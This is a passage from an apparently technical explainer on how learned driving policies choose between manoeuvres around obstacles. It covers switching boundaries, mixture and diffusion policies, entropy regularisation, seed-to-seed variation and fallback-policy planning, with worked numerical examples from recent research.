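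The objection is therefore convincing when the obstacle is far enough away that the car could also stop, and weaker when the obstacle is close. According to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), a less steep policy, meaning one with a lower Lipschitz constant, is more robust to noise, but applying one limit to all states can prevent the policy from reaching the optimal solution. When the best policy has a jump, approaching its performance may require ever larger Lipschitz constants (*Neural feedback approximation for stochastic control with degenerate diffusions*, 2026). Developers who smooth a policy to make the ride comfortable may widen the strip without noticing.

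### Sensor errors, memory and random choices

A jump in the policy also causes trouble when sensors are inaccurate. If a car is slightly left of the switching boundary but its sensors place it slightly to the right, the policy steers it back towards the boundary. Sontag describes how repeated errors of this kind can leave a system chattering around the boundary without settling on either manoeuvre. A very steep continuous policy has nearly the same problem.

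The survey's remedy is to keep to the chosen direction for a minimum time, even if it was the wrong one, until the system is certain to be clear of the boundary. For the blocked lane, this needn't take long. If the position error is at most 5 cm, the worst case is that the car is 5 cm to the right of the boundary and the policy sends it left. The car then has to move 10 cm before its measured position is certain to be on the left. With a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², this takes 0.2 s, during which the car travels 4 m. The delay is acceptable at 40 m, but much less so at 18 m.

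Keeping to a choice requires memory, so the action no longer depends on the current state alone. In *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021) study more generally what continuous control can't do. One of their examples is a simple wheeled robot that can turn on the spot but not slide sideways. No continuous policy based only on the current state can make it settle reliably at a given position and heading, even on an empty floor. As alternatives, they point to discontinuous control, hybrid control (which combines continuous motion with discrete switches) and control that varies with time.

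A policy that varies with time helps with the robot's inability to slide sideways, but it doesn't get a row of cars past an obstacle. If the action depends continuously on both the state and the time, neighbouring cars still stay together, so the same argument applies. It also applies to a network with continuous memory that always starts from the same value. To get the whole row past, the memory has to contain a discrete choice, such as a stored "left" or "right", and something has to set that choice.

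Perception and planning can also introduce unintended jumps in a policy's output. A parked van may hide a pedestrian from one position but not from another a few centimetres away. A planner that scores several candidate trajectories and follows the best one switches abruptly when a different trajectory scores highest. In such systems, the policy as a whole may be discontinuous even if every network in it is continuous.

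Random choices can also get round the obstruction. Elamvazhuthi (2026) proves in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* that a smooth policy with added noise can bring a system to its goal from every start with probability one. The policy pulls the system straight towards the goal with a strength proportional to its distance from the goal. The noise grows with the square of that distance, so it frees the system when it is stuck behind an obstacle but falls to zero at the goal.

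This result is of little use for driving. The proof gives no upper limit on the time the system takes, and the system may be stuck for a long time near an obstacle that isn't convex. The equations also keep the system out of obstacles only by pushing it back whenever it touches an edge, which for a car would already be a crash.

### An algorithm that learns to jump

Zou and colleagues developed an algorithm called multimodal policy optimization (MUPO) to train a policy with a jump. The network returns a mixture of two bell curves over actions. Each curve has a mean, a width and a weight, which is the probability of drawing the action from that curve. During training, the algorithm draws actions at random from the mixture, while in use the trained policy takes the mean of the curve with the larger weight.

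This last step produces the jump. Suppose one curve is centred on steering left and the other on steering right, and the weight of the left-hand curve falls smoothly from 0.51 to 0.49 as the car's starting position moves across the centre line. The two means hardly change, but the chosen action switches from the left-hand mean to the right-hand one when the weights cross at 0.5. The network's outputs are all still continuous functions of the state.

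The network might instead learn a single bell curve whose mean swings steeply from left to right. MUPO uses spectral normalisation to discourage this. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) explains the technique for walking robots. The technique divides each of the network's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. This limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Zou and colleagues set the limit to 1, so an abrupt change has to come from switching between the curves.

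MUPO subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the car violates the safety constraint. It also estimates the whole distribution of future reward for each action, not just the average, because going left and going right can lead to very different outcomes. The training objective includes a forward KL divergence term, which favours covering all the good actions. The weight of this term falls from 1 to 0 during training.

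With two bell curves, the policy can represent two actions in any one state. If one curve covers left and the other covers right, the policy needs a third to include braking in that state. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that such a mixture can't represent every distribution. They mention diffusion policies as a more flexible option, but note that finding a diffusion policy's most probable action takes a lot of computation.

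In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) have since trained a diffusion policy with a safety constraint. In one of their tasks, a simulated drone has to fly past obstacles to a goal. From nearly the same starting point, it sometimes takes the left route and sometimes the right. They argue that a policy without randomness commits to one group of safe actions, whereas a policy that samples from a single bell curve may average across the groups or put probability on unsafe actions between them.

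A diffusion policy is still partly constrained by continuity. It turns random noise into an action, and if its network is continuous, gradually changing the noise that gives "left" into the noise that gives "right" produces every action in between. These in-between actions can be made very rare, but not impossible. A single one doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because the policy acts again a fraction of a second later.

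### What the experiments show

Zou and colleagues tested MUPO in two simulated tasks and on a small robot. The first task, Bypass, is the blocked-lane simulation described earlier, in which the MUPO policy changed sides between starts at +0.01 m and −0.01 m. The boundary for that speed and heading therefore lies within this 2 cm interval, but three starts are too few to show how it moves when the car is faster or at an angle. They also can't show that the policy had to change sides, because always passing on the left might have been safe too.

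The continuous policies collided from a thin strip of positions, as the argument predicts for a policy that uses both sides. The simple model above suggests that a strip this narrow is plausible if the policy is fairly steep. The experiment shows what training produced, but not whether training could have found a safe continuous policy that stops or keeps to one side.

In the second task, Encounter, the car either goes ahead of another vehicle or gives way to it. This is closer to a case where a jump is unavoidable, but whether the policy had to jump depends on the range of starts. If braking was possible from all of them, a continuous policy could always have given way, though it would have lost some time.

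The robot's collision from the middle shows that the failure isn't confined to simulation. But at the trial's speed of 0.3 m/s, braking at a modest 1 m/s² would have stopped it within 4.5 cm. Stopping was physically possible, so the collision isn't evidence that every continuous policy would have failed.

One possible reason training produces a policy that crashes from the middle of the road is that rare crashes can lower the average reward less than a safe alternative would. Suppose the starting positions are spread evenly over 2 m and the car crashes from a strip 1 cm wide. One start in 200 then ends in a crash, so a crash penalty of C lowers the average reward by C/200. If the policy always passed on the left instead, the half of the cars that start on the right would take a detour. A detour that reduces a car's reward by c would lower the average by c/2. Always passing on the left is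 therefore better only if C is more than 100 times c. If the policy changes more sharply with position and the strip is only 1 mm wide, C has to be more than 1,000 times c.

Zou and colleagues write that a sufficiently large penalty makes the algorithm converge to a policy that satisfies the constraint. For a continuous policy, this calculation suggests how large the penalty may have to be, and that the required penalty can grow as the policy becomes steeper. Methods that limit the expected number of violations have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues point out that a policy can meet such a limit on average while individual trajectories still break the constraint. Random test drives may also miss the problem, as they did with one of the continuous policies in Bypass.

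## How training settles on one manoeuvre

A policy can end up always passing on the left even if passing on the right would have earned the same reward. In the simplest case, the policy chooses only how far to steer.

### A reward with two peaks

Let the steering action a be −1 for a good swerve to the left, +1 for a good swerve to the right and 0 for straight into the obstacle. The reward is the sum of two bell-shaped curves of width s, one centred on each swerve:

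r(a) = e^(−(a+1)²/(2s²)) + e^(−(a−1)²/(2s²))

With s = 0.3, either swerve earns 1 and driving straight on earns less than 0.01.

Let a Gaussian policy's bell curve have mean μ and width σ. The width is the exploration noise, which determines how widely the car's trial actions scatter around the mean. Training adjusts μ to raise the average reward of these scattered actions, which can differ a lot from the reward at μ itself. As *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) explains, this average is a convolution of the policy's bell curve with the reward, and it smooths the reward. Here it turns each reward peak into a lower, wider one. If v² = s² + σ², the expected reward is

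J(μ) = (s/v) · [e^(−(μ+1)²/(2v²)) + e^(−(μ−1)²/(2v²))]

The slope of J is zero where μ = tanh(μ/v²). If v² is at least 1, the only solution is μ = 0, so the expected reward peaks only at straight ahead. If v² is below 1, there are two more solutions, one on each side. The expected reward peaks at these two, and straight ahead is the low point between them. With s = 0.3, the change comes at σ = √0.91, or about 0.95.

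| Exploration noise σ | Best mean μ | Expected reward there | Expected reward at μ = 0 | Chance of steering to −0.7 or further left from the best mean on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 24% (mean at 0) |
| 0.9 | ±0.53 | 0.366 | 0.363 | 9% |
| 0.7 | ±0.92 | 0.408 | 0.333 | 1% |
| 0.5 | ±0.99 | 0.516 | 0.236 | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | ±1.00 | 0.832 | 0.036 | effectively zero |

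At σ = 1, the best mean is the one steering angle that hits the obstacle. The actions scatter so widely that a mean in the middle lets the car benefit from both swerves, and its average reward is 0.36, compared with 0.33 for a mean at +1. If a developer stopped training here and removed the noise, the car would drive straight into the obstacle. The Gaussian policy of Liu and colleagues had a similar problem and hardly moved when it started between several goals.

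Minimising the noise from the start doesn't always work. According to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), too little noise leaves the expected reward so uneven that training becomes unstable, although too much can smooth away the optimal solution.

### How chance picks a side

Training usually adjusts the noise together with the mean. In this example, once the policy has settled on one side, its expected reward rises as its noise shrinks. But while the mean is still at zero, the expected reward is highest at σ ≈ 0.95, exactly where the single peak splits in two. From there, the policy can increase its expected reward only by moving to one side and reducing its noise at the same time, and both sides are equally good.

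The algorithm has no direct access to the curve J, so it estimates the slope from a batch of trial actions. With the mean at zero and σ = 0.9, about 14 of every 100 actions fall within 0.3 of the right-hand swerve, and about as many fall within 0.3 of the left-hand one. One batch might contain 17 good swerves to the right and 12 to the left. The update then moves the mean slightly to the right, so the next batch will probably contain more swerves to the right, which move it further. A different random seed might have produced more good swerves to the left and moved the mean that way instead.

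The last column of the table shows why the choice becomes hard to reverse. At σ = 0.5, a policy that has settled on swerving right makes a clear swerve to the left about once in 2,800 actions. At σ = 0.2 it almost never does, so further training gives it no evidence that swerving left works equally well.

A real driving network computes a different mean for each state, but it uses the same weights for all of them. An update that moves the mean to the left in one state therefore tends to move it left in similar states, so chance early in training can determine the side for many starting positions at once. Existing theory doesn't yet predict how often this happens. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) describes a view of Gaussian training as a series of less and less smoothed problems, but notes that there is little theory about such series. It adds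 that the known convergence results for a standard algorithm no longer hold when the noise is learned along with everything else, as is common in practice.

### Rewarding the policy for being random

Entropy-regularised learning counteracts early commitment by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy's action distribution, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Let the action value Q(a) be the expected total reward after the car takes action a in a given state. The average of Q plus the bonus is highest under the Boltzmann distribution, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) discusses this distribution as a target for training.

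If swerving to either side has a value of 10, braking 9 and driving straight −100, the ideal policy with α = 1 swerves left 42% of the time, swerves right 42% of the time and brakes 16% of the time. With α = 0.1, it still swerves left and right equally often, but brakes only about once in 44,000 encounters. At this lower α, raising the value of swerving right from 10 to 10.1 makes the policy go right 73% of the time. Lowering α therefore nearly eliminates manoeuvres that are only slightly worse than the best, but keeps those that are equally good.

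The ideal policy can have several peaks, but a policy with one bell curve can't reproduce them. The algorithm has to find the bell curve that fits best, and the result depends on how it measures the fit. It usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical but isn't symmetric. With π for the policy and p for the target, the two versions are:

- Reverse KL: the average of ln(π(a)/p(a)) over actions drawn from the policy.
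- Forward KL: the average of ln(p(a)/π(a)) over actions drawn from the target.

Suppose the target consists of two equal bell curves of width 0.3, centred on −1 and +1. The table compares two candidate policies, and a lower number means a better fit.

| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve on the right-hand peak (mean 1, width 0.3) | 0.69 | 10.4 |
| One wide bell curve over both peaks (mean 0, width 1.04) | 1.27 | 0.55 |

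Reverse KL penalises a policy heavily for taking actions that the target almost never takes, such as driving straight on. It hardly penalises the policy for missing one of the peaks, so the narrow curve fits better. A narrow curve on the left would fit equally well, and which one training produces is again a matter of chance. Soft actor-critic, a widely used entropy-regularised algorithm, uses reverse KL.

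Forward KL penalises a policy for missing any manoeuvre in the target, so training with it favours the wide curve, whose most probable action is to drive into the obstacle. This is called mode averaging. Forward KL is safer when the policy has more than one bell curve, as in Zou and colleagues' MUPO algorithm, because each curve can cover a different side of the obstacle.

The entropy bonus can still help a policy with a single bell curve find a better solution. In experiments on a simple grid, *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found that more random policies smoothed the optimisation problem and led to better solutions, even when the algorithm knew the exact slope. The bonus may therefore delay the choice of a side, but it can't give a single bell curve two peaks.

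### What else tips the choice

A small difference in reward can determine which swerve a policy learns if its noise shrinks slowly. If the right-hand swerve in the first example earns 1% more than the left-hand one, the best mean at σ = 0.95 moves from 0 to about +0.24. A policy that reduces its noise slowly is then already well to the right when a separate peak appears on the left. But if the noise starts at 0.5 and the initial weights put the mean on the left, the policy climbs the left-hand peak and is likely to stay there, earning 1% less than it could.

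Driving rewards contain many terms that could have this effect. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulated cars that learn by driving among copies of themselves, each with its own random reward coefficients. Cars with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, though raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no further difference. Another coefficient rewarded cars for driving up to 0.3 m to one side of the lane centre, and for most values they shifted accordingly. In the blocked lane, a shift of 10 cm at 18 m was enough to leave only one side open.

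The policy in *CounterPlay* (2026) takes such coefficients as an input, so changing them after training makes the same frozen network drive in different styles. When the researchers compare styles from the same starting state, they reuse the same random draws so that differences in outcome aren't just due to independent sampling.

A reward can also tie a policy to one person's habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks* (Emuna, Borowsky and Biess, 2020) used an obstacle-avoidance task in which the reward deducted 20 points at every step for each metre between the car and a human driver's average line. A crash lost 100 points and ended the run. Driving one metre from the human's line for five steps therefore lost as many points as the crash penalty. The policy had three bell curves and could in principle have represented several manoeuvres,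 but this reward strongly favoured the human's.

Early crashes can discourage a manoeuvre before the policy has learned to perform it. Suppose a well-executed swerve earns a reward of 10, braking earns 8 and a crash earns −100. If early swerves crash half the time, they earn −45 on average, while braking earns 8 from the first attempt. Swerving becomes the better choice only once it crashes less than 1.8% of the time. Before then, the algorithm may have made swerves too rare for the policy to improve at them. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) mention a known trap of this kind, in which poor random actions early in training may lead to a solution that never earns a high reward, but they didn't test it separately.

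The driving data can have a similar influence when a policy learns from recordings instead of its own trials. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) compares policies trained on different mixtures of recorded driving. Policies trained on more random data made more progress but collided more often in safety-critical tests. The paper attributes this to the many senseless actions in random driving, such as swerving on a straight road, which make going straight look good by comparison, so the policy learns to give it a high value.

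Training traffic matters for the same reason. If the left lane is usually occupied in the simulator, swerves to the left will crash more often and the policy will learn to avoid them, even where the left lane is free. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, used the effect of training conditions on policies to improve training. They started with identical copies of a policy, trained each on a different mix of roads and traffic, and kept the mixes that produced the best driving. Over several rounds, this reduced the loss in their overall performance score by up to 25% compared with the baseline. The score doesn't show whether the policies changed manoeuvre.

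Developers may make the final selection themselves, by training several policies and keeping the one with the highest score. If one policy brakes and another swerves, they are also choosing a manoeuvre. Clary and colleagues warn that when scores are noisy, the highest one tends to overestimate how good that policy is.

### Scores vary, but do manoeuvres?

Most studies of run-to-run variation compare scores, which do not reliably show which manoeuvre a policy uses. Two policies that pass an obstacle on opposite sides may score the same, while two that both brake may score differently because one brakes later. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot-arm policy that inserted a peg into a hole in 85% of real-world trials, but did so with a single grasp in only 22%. Most of its successes therefore involved another attempt, such as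 dropping the peg and picking it up again, which the success rate alone does not show.

Older work on simple tasks shows that a new seed can change both the score and the behaviour. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this variation to the network's random initial weights and the experience it then receives. They trained 1,000 policies with the same algorithm to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The final scores had two peaks, with most policies near −450 and a smaller group near −250. In a task with a cliff, some policies got stuck in a corner in every run and a few always jumped straight off the cliff, neither of which solves the task.

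Rare outcomes are easy to miss with only a few training runs. In another of their tasks, about 5% of runs produced very poor policies. A set of ten runs would include no such policy about 60% of the time, and a manoeuvre that appeared in one run in twenty would be absent just as often.

Clary and colleagues distinguished variation between training runs from variation within one policy. They trained ten policies per algorithm on each of five Atari video games and had every policy play 100 times. In Q\*bert, the scores of single policies trained with one of the algorithms had two peaks, so the same policy did well in some attempts and badly in others. In Space Invaders, two peaks appeared when the researchers combined the scores of all ten policies. An average over all attempts would not show this difference.

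The closest evidence on driving comes from imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used different random seeds to train two networks on the same ten hours of simulated driving. They tested both in dense traffic, in a town and weather that were not in the training data. One network used more throttle and hit other vehicles more often, and its braking seemed to generalise less well. The other had fewer collisions and completed more trips, but often stopped when there was no threat and ran out of time.

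This looks like a real difference in how readily the two cars brake, but the comparison involves only two networks, and the description of their braking is partly the researchers' impression. Codevilla and colleagues also trained the same model 12 times. Their measure of variation in success rate was 23% on empty roads and 42% in dense traffic. When the networks started with weights pretrained on ordinary photographs, the figures fell to 4% and 38%. Fixing some of the initial weights reduced the variation much less in dense traffic. Since the training data were the same each time, the remaining differences came from the other initial weights and the order of the examples. Reinforcement learning has a further source of variation, because each policy collects its own data.

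Recent studies of learned driving still report mainly scores. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained two sets of policies with the same effective settings in the MetaDrive simulator. They counted an episode as catastrophic if its safety cost exceeded four times the permitted budget. The share of catastrophic episodes differed between the two sets by 7 to 8 percentage points, depending on the difficulty. On the hardest setting, the difference was 11.5 points for the four seeds that appeared in both sets, so reusing a seed didn't reproduce the result.

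That difference is nearly as large as the 12.2-point improvement that Tetteh and Fleming measured for their new training method in the same setting. With the new method, 29% of episodes had no safety cost but also very little reward, compared with 5% for the standard method. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from cars that did less.

*MOVER* (2026) tests policies from three training seeds on 220 routes each and reports success rates and infractions. A search found no driving study from 2025 or 2026 that records which manoeuvre each seed produces for the same hazard. Such a study may exist, but for now it is unknown how often retraining alone turns a braking car into a swerving one.

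In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms, four networks trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials. They differed in whether the arm started to move at all. The researchers also tested some networks twice to measure how much scores varied without retraining. For another type of policy, scores from four seeds differed no more than expected by chance, so results from one training method may not carry over to another.

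### The same manoeuvre for different reasons

Two networks can also behave identically while relying on different information. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extends the idea to policies. Under its definition, two policies trained on the same data must visit the same states with the same probabilities and take the same actions there, but differ internally by some chosen measure. A policy that passes on the left and one that passes on the right don't meet this definition, because they behave differently.

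The researchers simulated a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to copy it, each with a different seed. They then compared the networks using a model checker rather than sample drives. A model checker is a program that works out every state a policy can reach and the probability of each transition. The networks fell into ten groups with different behaviour. The largest contained 82 networks that behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The other 18 networks failed at least some of the time.

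Gross and colleagues then measured how strongly a small change in each input affected each network's output. Among the 82 taxis that behaved identically, some networks depended more on the fuel level and others more on the taxi's position. These differences had no effect on the original task, but the networks diverged when the researchers increased the number of jobs from five to seven. Of five selected networks, one still always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 18% of the time and two never succeeded. The experiment shows that identical behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee identical behaviour on another, but it doesn't show that the ranking of inputs predicts which network will fail.

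Two cars could differ in the same way. Both might brake for every obstacle on a test track, but one network might respond to the obstacle's shape and the other to the shadow underneath. On an overcast day, only the first car would brake. Exact agreement is much less likely for cars than for the taxi, which has only six possible actions. Two driving networks will almost always steer slightly differently, so a practical test would have to compare which manoeuvre they choose from the same state.

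## Policies that keep several manoeuvres available

A policy that has learned only to pass on the left may crash when a cyclist is on that side, even if the car has room to stop. Designers therefore sometimes try to keep manoeuvres that ordinary training would discard. The oldest method trains a separate policy for each manoeuvre and chooses between them while driving. More recent systems use one network that can produce several trajectories for the same situation.

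### Training a second policy to be different

In Lecerf and colleagues' study, a car turning left can cross quickly ahead of the oncoming cars or slowly between them. Its path is fixed, and the policy chooses among six accelerations from −4 to +2 m/s². The policy loses 0.1 points for each time step and 5 for a collision, so the fast crossing scores higher.

The second policy, which trained alongside the first, received this penalty for resembling it at the end of each run:

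R = −α / (M + δ)

M measures how differently the two policies behave. It is the sum of the differences between the distribution of the car's speeds in the run just finished and the first policy's recent average distribution. M ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no speed in common. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and δ prevents division by zero.

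With the published values, α = 1 and δ = 0.1, a run with exactly the same speeds as the first policy loses 10 points, twice as many as a crash. A run with M = 1.4 loses only 0.67. Even if the slow crossing takes ten steps longer, which loses another point, the second policy still scores much better than if it copied the first.

When the penalty strength α was too small, the second policy still copied the first. Above a critical value, it changed to the slow crossing. Lecerf and colleagues warn that too large an α may produce a policy that differs from the first but performs the driving task poorly.

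They then enlarged the collision radius of the first oncoming car by 50% to imitate uncertainty about its position. The fast policy now collided, while the slow one stayed safe. This shows that the slow alternative can help, but the larger radius affected exactly the place where the fast policy drives. Uncertainty about the next oncoming car might have affected the slow policy more.

The method also depends on what M compares. In the blocked lane, mirror-image swerves to the left and right have the same speeds, so M would be 0 and the penalty would treat them as the same behaviour. A designer who wanted both swerves would need M to compare sideways positions or the turning angle around the obstacle.

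### Switching to the fallback in time

A second policy is useful only if something switches to it at the right moment. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022), in *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, added a planner that makes this switch. They used the same left turn, but each oncoming driver could either be aggressive or slow down for the turning car. They had trained both policies only with aggressive drivers.

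While the car drives, the planner simulates each policy against the possible combinations of drivers, leaving out combinations that contradict the speeds observed so far. It then uses the policy with the fewest simulated collisions.

The slow policy may have to take over from the fast one halfway through the approach, in a position it would never have reached by itself. Half of its training runs therefore started from states the fast policy had visited. The table gives the results for 200 combinations of drivers.

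| Controller | Runs without a collision | Average score in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 49.6% | −1.20 |
| Slow policy alone, ordinary starts | 88.5% | −1.50 |
| Slow policy alone, also trained on hand-overs | 95.4% | −1.47 |
| Planner with both, ordinary starts | 89.0% | −1.38 |
| Planner with both, slow policy also trained on hand-overs | 100% | −1.24 |

Without hand-over training, the planner with two policies did worse than the better-trained slow policy alone. With it, the car never collided and crossed almost as quickly as the fast policy. At 0.1 points per step, a crossing took about 12 steps, compared with 15 for the slow policy alone.

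The perfect result is partly due to the set-up. The planner simulated the oncoming cars using the same two models of driver behaviour that controlled them, so it only had to work out which model applied to each car. Real drivers don't follow either model exactly.

### Switching between timid and aggressive driving

In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) had earlier combined two policies in a system called H-REIL. They wanted it to make the abrupt changes that near-accidents require, which a smooth policy handles badly.

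H-REIL has one policy that imitates timid driving and another that imitates aggressive driving. A third policy, trained by reinforcement learning, selects which of the two controls the car for the next few time steps. Its reward includes a small penalty for every step and a large one for a collision. Choosing between two options is much easier to learn than choosing every steering angle and pedal position.

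Cao and colleagues tested H-REIL in five simulated situations, including a car ahead that stops abruptly and an oncoming car that cuts into the lane. In the more realistic of their two simulators, H-REIL collided less often than the aggressive policy. It collided about as often as the timid policy but finished sooner. In a separate comparison of merging manoeuvres, 49 people rated its driving higher than the alternatives.

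Switching between policies at the right time matters more here than having a variety of them. The researchers describe a simple decision problem in which always being aggressive or always being timid scores zero, switching at random loses points, and switching at the right moments gains a point every step. They also prove that the best possible switching rule can't do worse than either policy alone, since it could always choose the same one. That guarantee doesn't apply to the switching rule that training finds.

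They also weighted time and collisions so that neither policy alone would be the obvious choice. With a heavier collision penalty, the timid policy might have been best throughout. Timid and aggressive are driving styles, not manoeuvres, although in a given encounter the style may determine whether the car passes behind or ahead of another vehicle.

### What happens when one network copies several manoeuvres

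Cao and colleagues also trained a single network on the timid and aggressive examples together. When it crossed an intersection, its arrival times fell into two groups, 20 to 22 seconds and 25 to 28 seconds. It had learned milder versions of both styles but had not learned when to use each.

Other networks lose one of the manoeuvres or average them, depending partly on how training measures error. If half the drivers steer 2 degrees left and half steer 2 degrees right, driving straight on gives the lowest average squared error. With absolute error, steering 2 degrees left, 2 degrees right or straight on are equally good, since each is wrong by 2 degrees on average. If 60% of the drivers go left, steering 2 degrees left becomes the best answer, with an average error of 1.6 degrees, and the network loses the manoeuvre that the other 40% chose.

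*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises several ways to avoid both outcomes. Some networks receive an extra input that represents a plan, so different plans can lead to different actions. Others divide the possible actions into groups and choose a group first. Still others learn to score actions and search for the one with the best score, which takes more computation while the robot is running. Diffusion policies have become a popular alternative.

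### How a diffusion policy turns noise into a trajectory

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from recorded actions. In training, the algorithm takes a recorded action a, draws random noise ε from a bell curve, and mixes them:

x = √ᾱ · a + √(1−ᾱ) · ε

The noisy action x is almost the original action when ᾱ is close to 1 and almost pure noise when ᾱ is close to 0. The network takes x, the noise level and the car's observation as input and predicts the noise. To produce an action, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an action remains. This action is usually a short trajectory, given as a sequence of steering commands or positions.

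Training minimises the squared error, but this need not lead back to mode averaging. To see why, suppose that the recorded drivers swerve left (a = −1) and right (a = +1) equally often. Given a noisy action x, the estimate of the original action with the lowest squared error is tanh(√ᾱ · x/(1−ᾱ)). The table gives this estimate for x = 0.5, a noisy action slightly to the right.

| ᾱ | Amount of noise | Best estimate of the original action |
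|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | high | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | medium | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | low | 1.00 |

With a lot of noise, x could easily have come from either swerve, so the best estimate averages over both and is close to straight ahead. As the noise falls, x almost certainly came from a swerve to the right, and the estimate becomes an average over swerves to that side only. If the policy adds no fresh noise along the way, the car swerves to the same side as the starting noise, which is right half the time and left the other half.

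### Diffusion policies that use only one strategy

A diffusion policy can therefore represent both swerves, but after training it may still use only one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The block starts half a turn away from its target orientation, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. They added a mirror image of every example to each training batch, so both directions appeared equally often.

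Ten policies, trained with different seeds, each ran 50 times from the same kind of starting position. On average, a policy went in its more common direction in 97.6% of runs. Eight of the ten never went the other way, and the more common direction differed between seeds. The examples favoured neither side, so chance in training must have determined each policy's direction, as in the previous section's account of reinforcement learning.

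To test whether diffusion itself was the cause, Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal noise removal directly from the examples, without a network. This version used both directions about equally. From 256 samples of starting noise, it produced actions close to 174 different recorded examples, compared with an average of only 2.6 for the trained networks.

The fault therefore lay in what the networks had learned. In the swerving example, the ideal estimate changes sharply from −1 to +1 around x = 0 when there is little noise. If a network learns too gradual a change and also has a slight bias to the right, even starting noise on the left may lead to a swerve to the right. The measurements fit this explanation. At the noise level where the two directions begin to separate, the networks responded to the difference only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal estimate does.

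Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak response to standard training, which pairs actions with noise at random, so that noisy versions of the two strategies overlap a great deal. They instead draw the noise for a whole batch and match it to the actions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Actions to the left tend to be matched with noise on the left, which makes the two strategies easier for the network to separate. The method doesn't need labels for the strategies.

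| Task (number of seeds) | Preferred strategy, standard training | Preferred strategy, matched noise | Task performance, standard → matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (10) | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% → 95.4% of target covered |
| Stack Blocks (3) | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% success |
| Place Bread (3) | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% → 97.8% success |

In the last two tasks, the strategies differ in which robot arm acts first. The table gives the share of runs that used whichever strategy was more common, so even a perfectly balanced policy would score above 50% on average. For 50 runs of Push-T, its expected score is about 56%, so the result of 65% is closer to balance than a comparison with 50% suggests.

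Keeping more strategies lowered the success rate in harder tasks. In an object-rotation task with four strategies, standard training lost one strategy completely and succeeded 86.7% of the time. Matching the noise restored the missing strategy, but that strategy succeeded only 40% of the time, and overall success fell to 73.3%. On a real humanoid robot, with one policy per method, success fell from 75% to 60% in one task and from 100% to 90% in another.

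These experiments don't involve driving. Zhang and colleagues think the problem is particularly severe in robotics because actions are described by fewer numbers than images, which leaves less room to keep the strategies separate in the noise. A car's planned path also has only a few positions, so the same problem could well arise in driving.

### Giving each intention its own starting point

Driving data add a further difficulty because each recorded scene contains only what one driver did. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER*, argue that a planner trained to reproduce one trajectory per scene does best by putting all its probability on that trajectory. They treat every scene as unique, but a network could still learn both manoeuvres if some drivers brake and others swerve in similar scenes. Zhang and colleagues show, however, that even balanced examples aren't always enough.

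DiffusionDrive, an earlier planner, deals with this by giving each driving intention its own starting point. It groups recorded trajectories into clusters and uses a typical trajectory from each as an "anchor". One anchor might represent a lane change and another driving straight on. The planner adds a limited amount of noise to each anchor, rather than starting from pure noise, and denoises the result to produce one or more proposals per intention. A separate network then selects the trajectory the car will follow.

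This keeps the proposals varied, but many of them are poor. In each scene, training corrects the shape of only the trajectory whose anchor is closest to what the human driver did, so the others can run off the road or into another car. *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to improve these other trajectories. It comes from a different group than MUPO.

### Why comparing all proposals can remove a manoeuvre

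DiffusionDriveV2 uses group relative policy optimisation. The planner generates a group of trajectories and calculates each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the planner proposes two ways to pass an obstacle and two ways to brake. All four are safe, but passing scores higher because the car makes more progress.

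| Proposal | Reward | Advantage among all four | Advantage within its manoeuvre | Advantage used in DiffusionDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with a wide margin | 0.9 | +1.2 | +1 | +1 |
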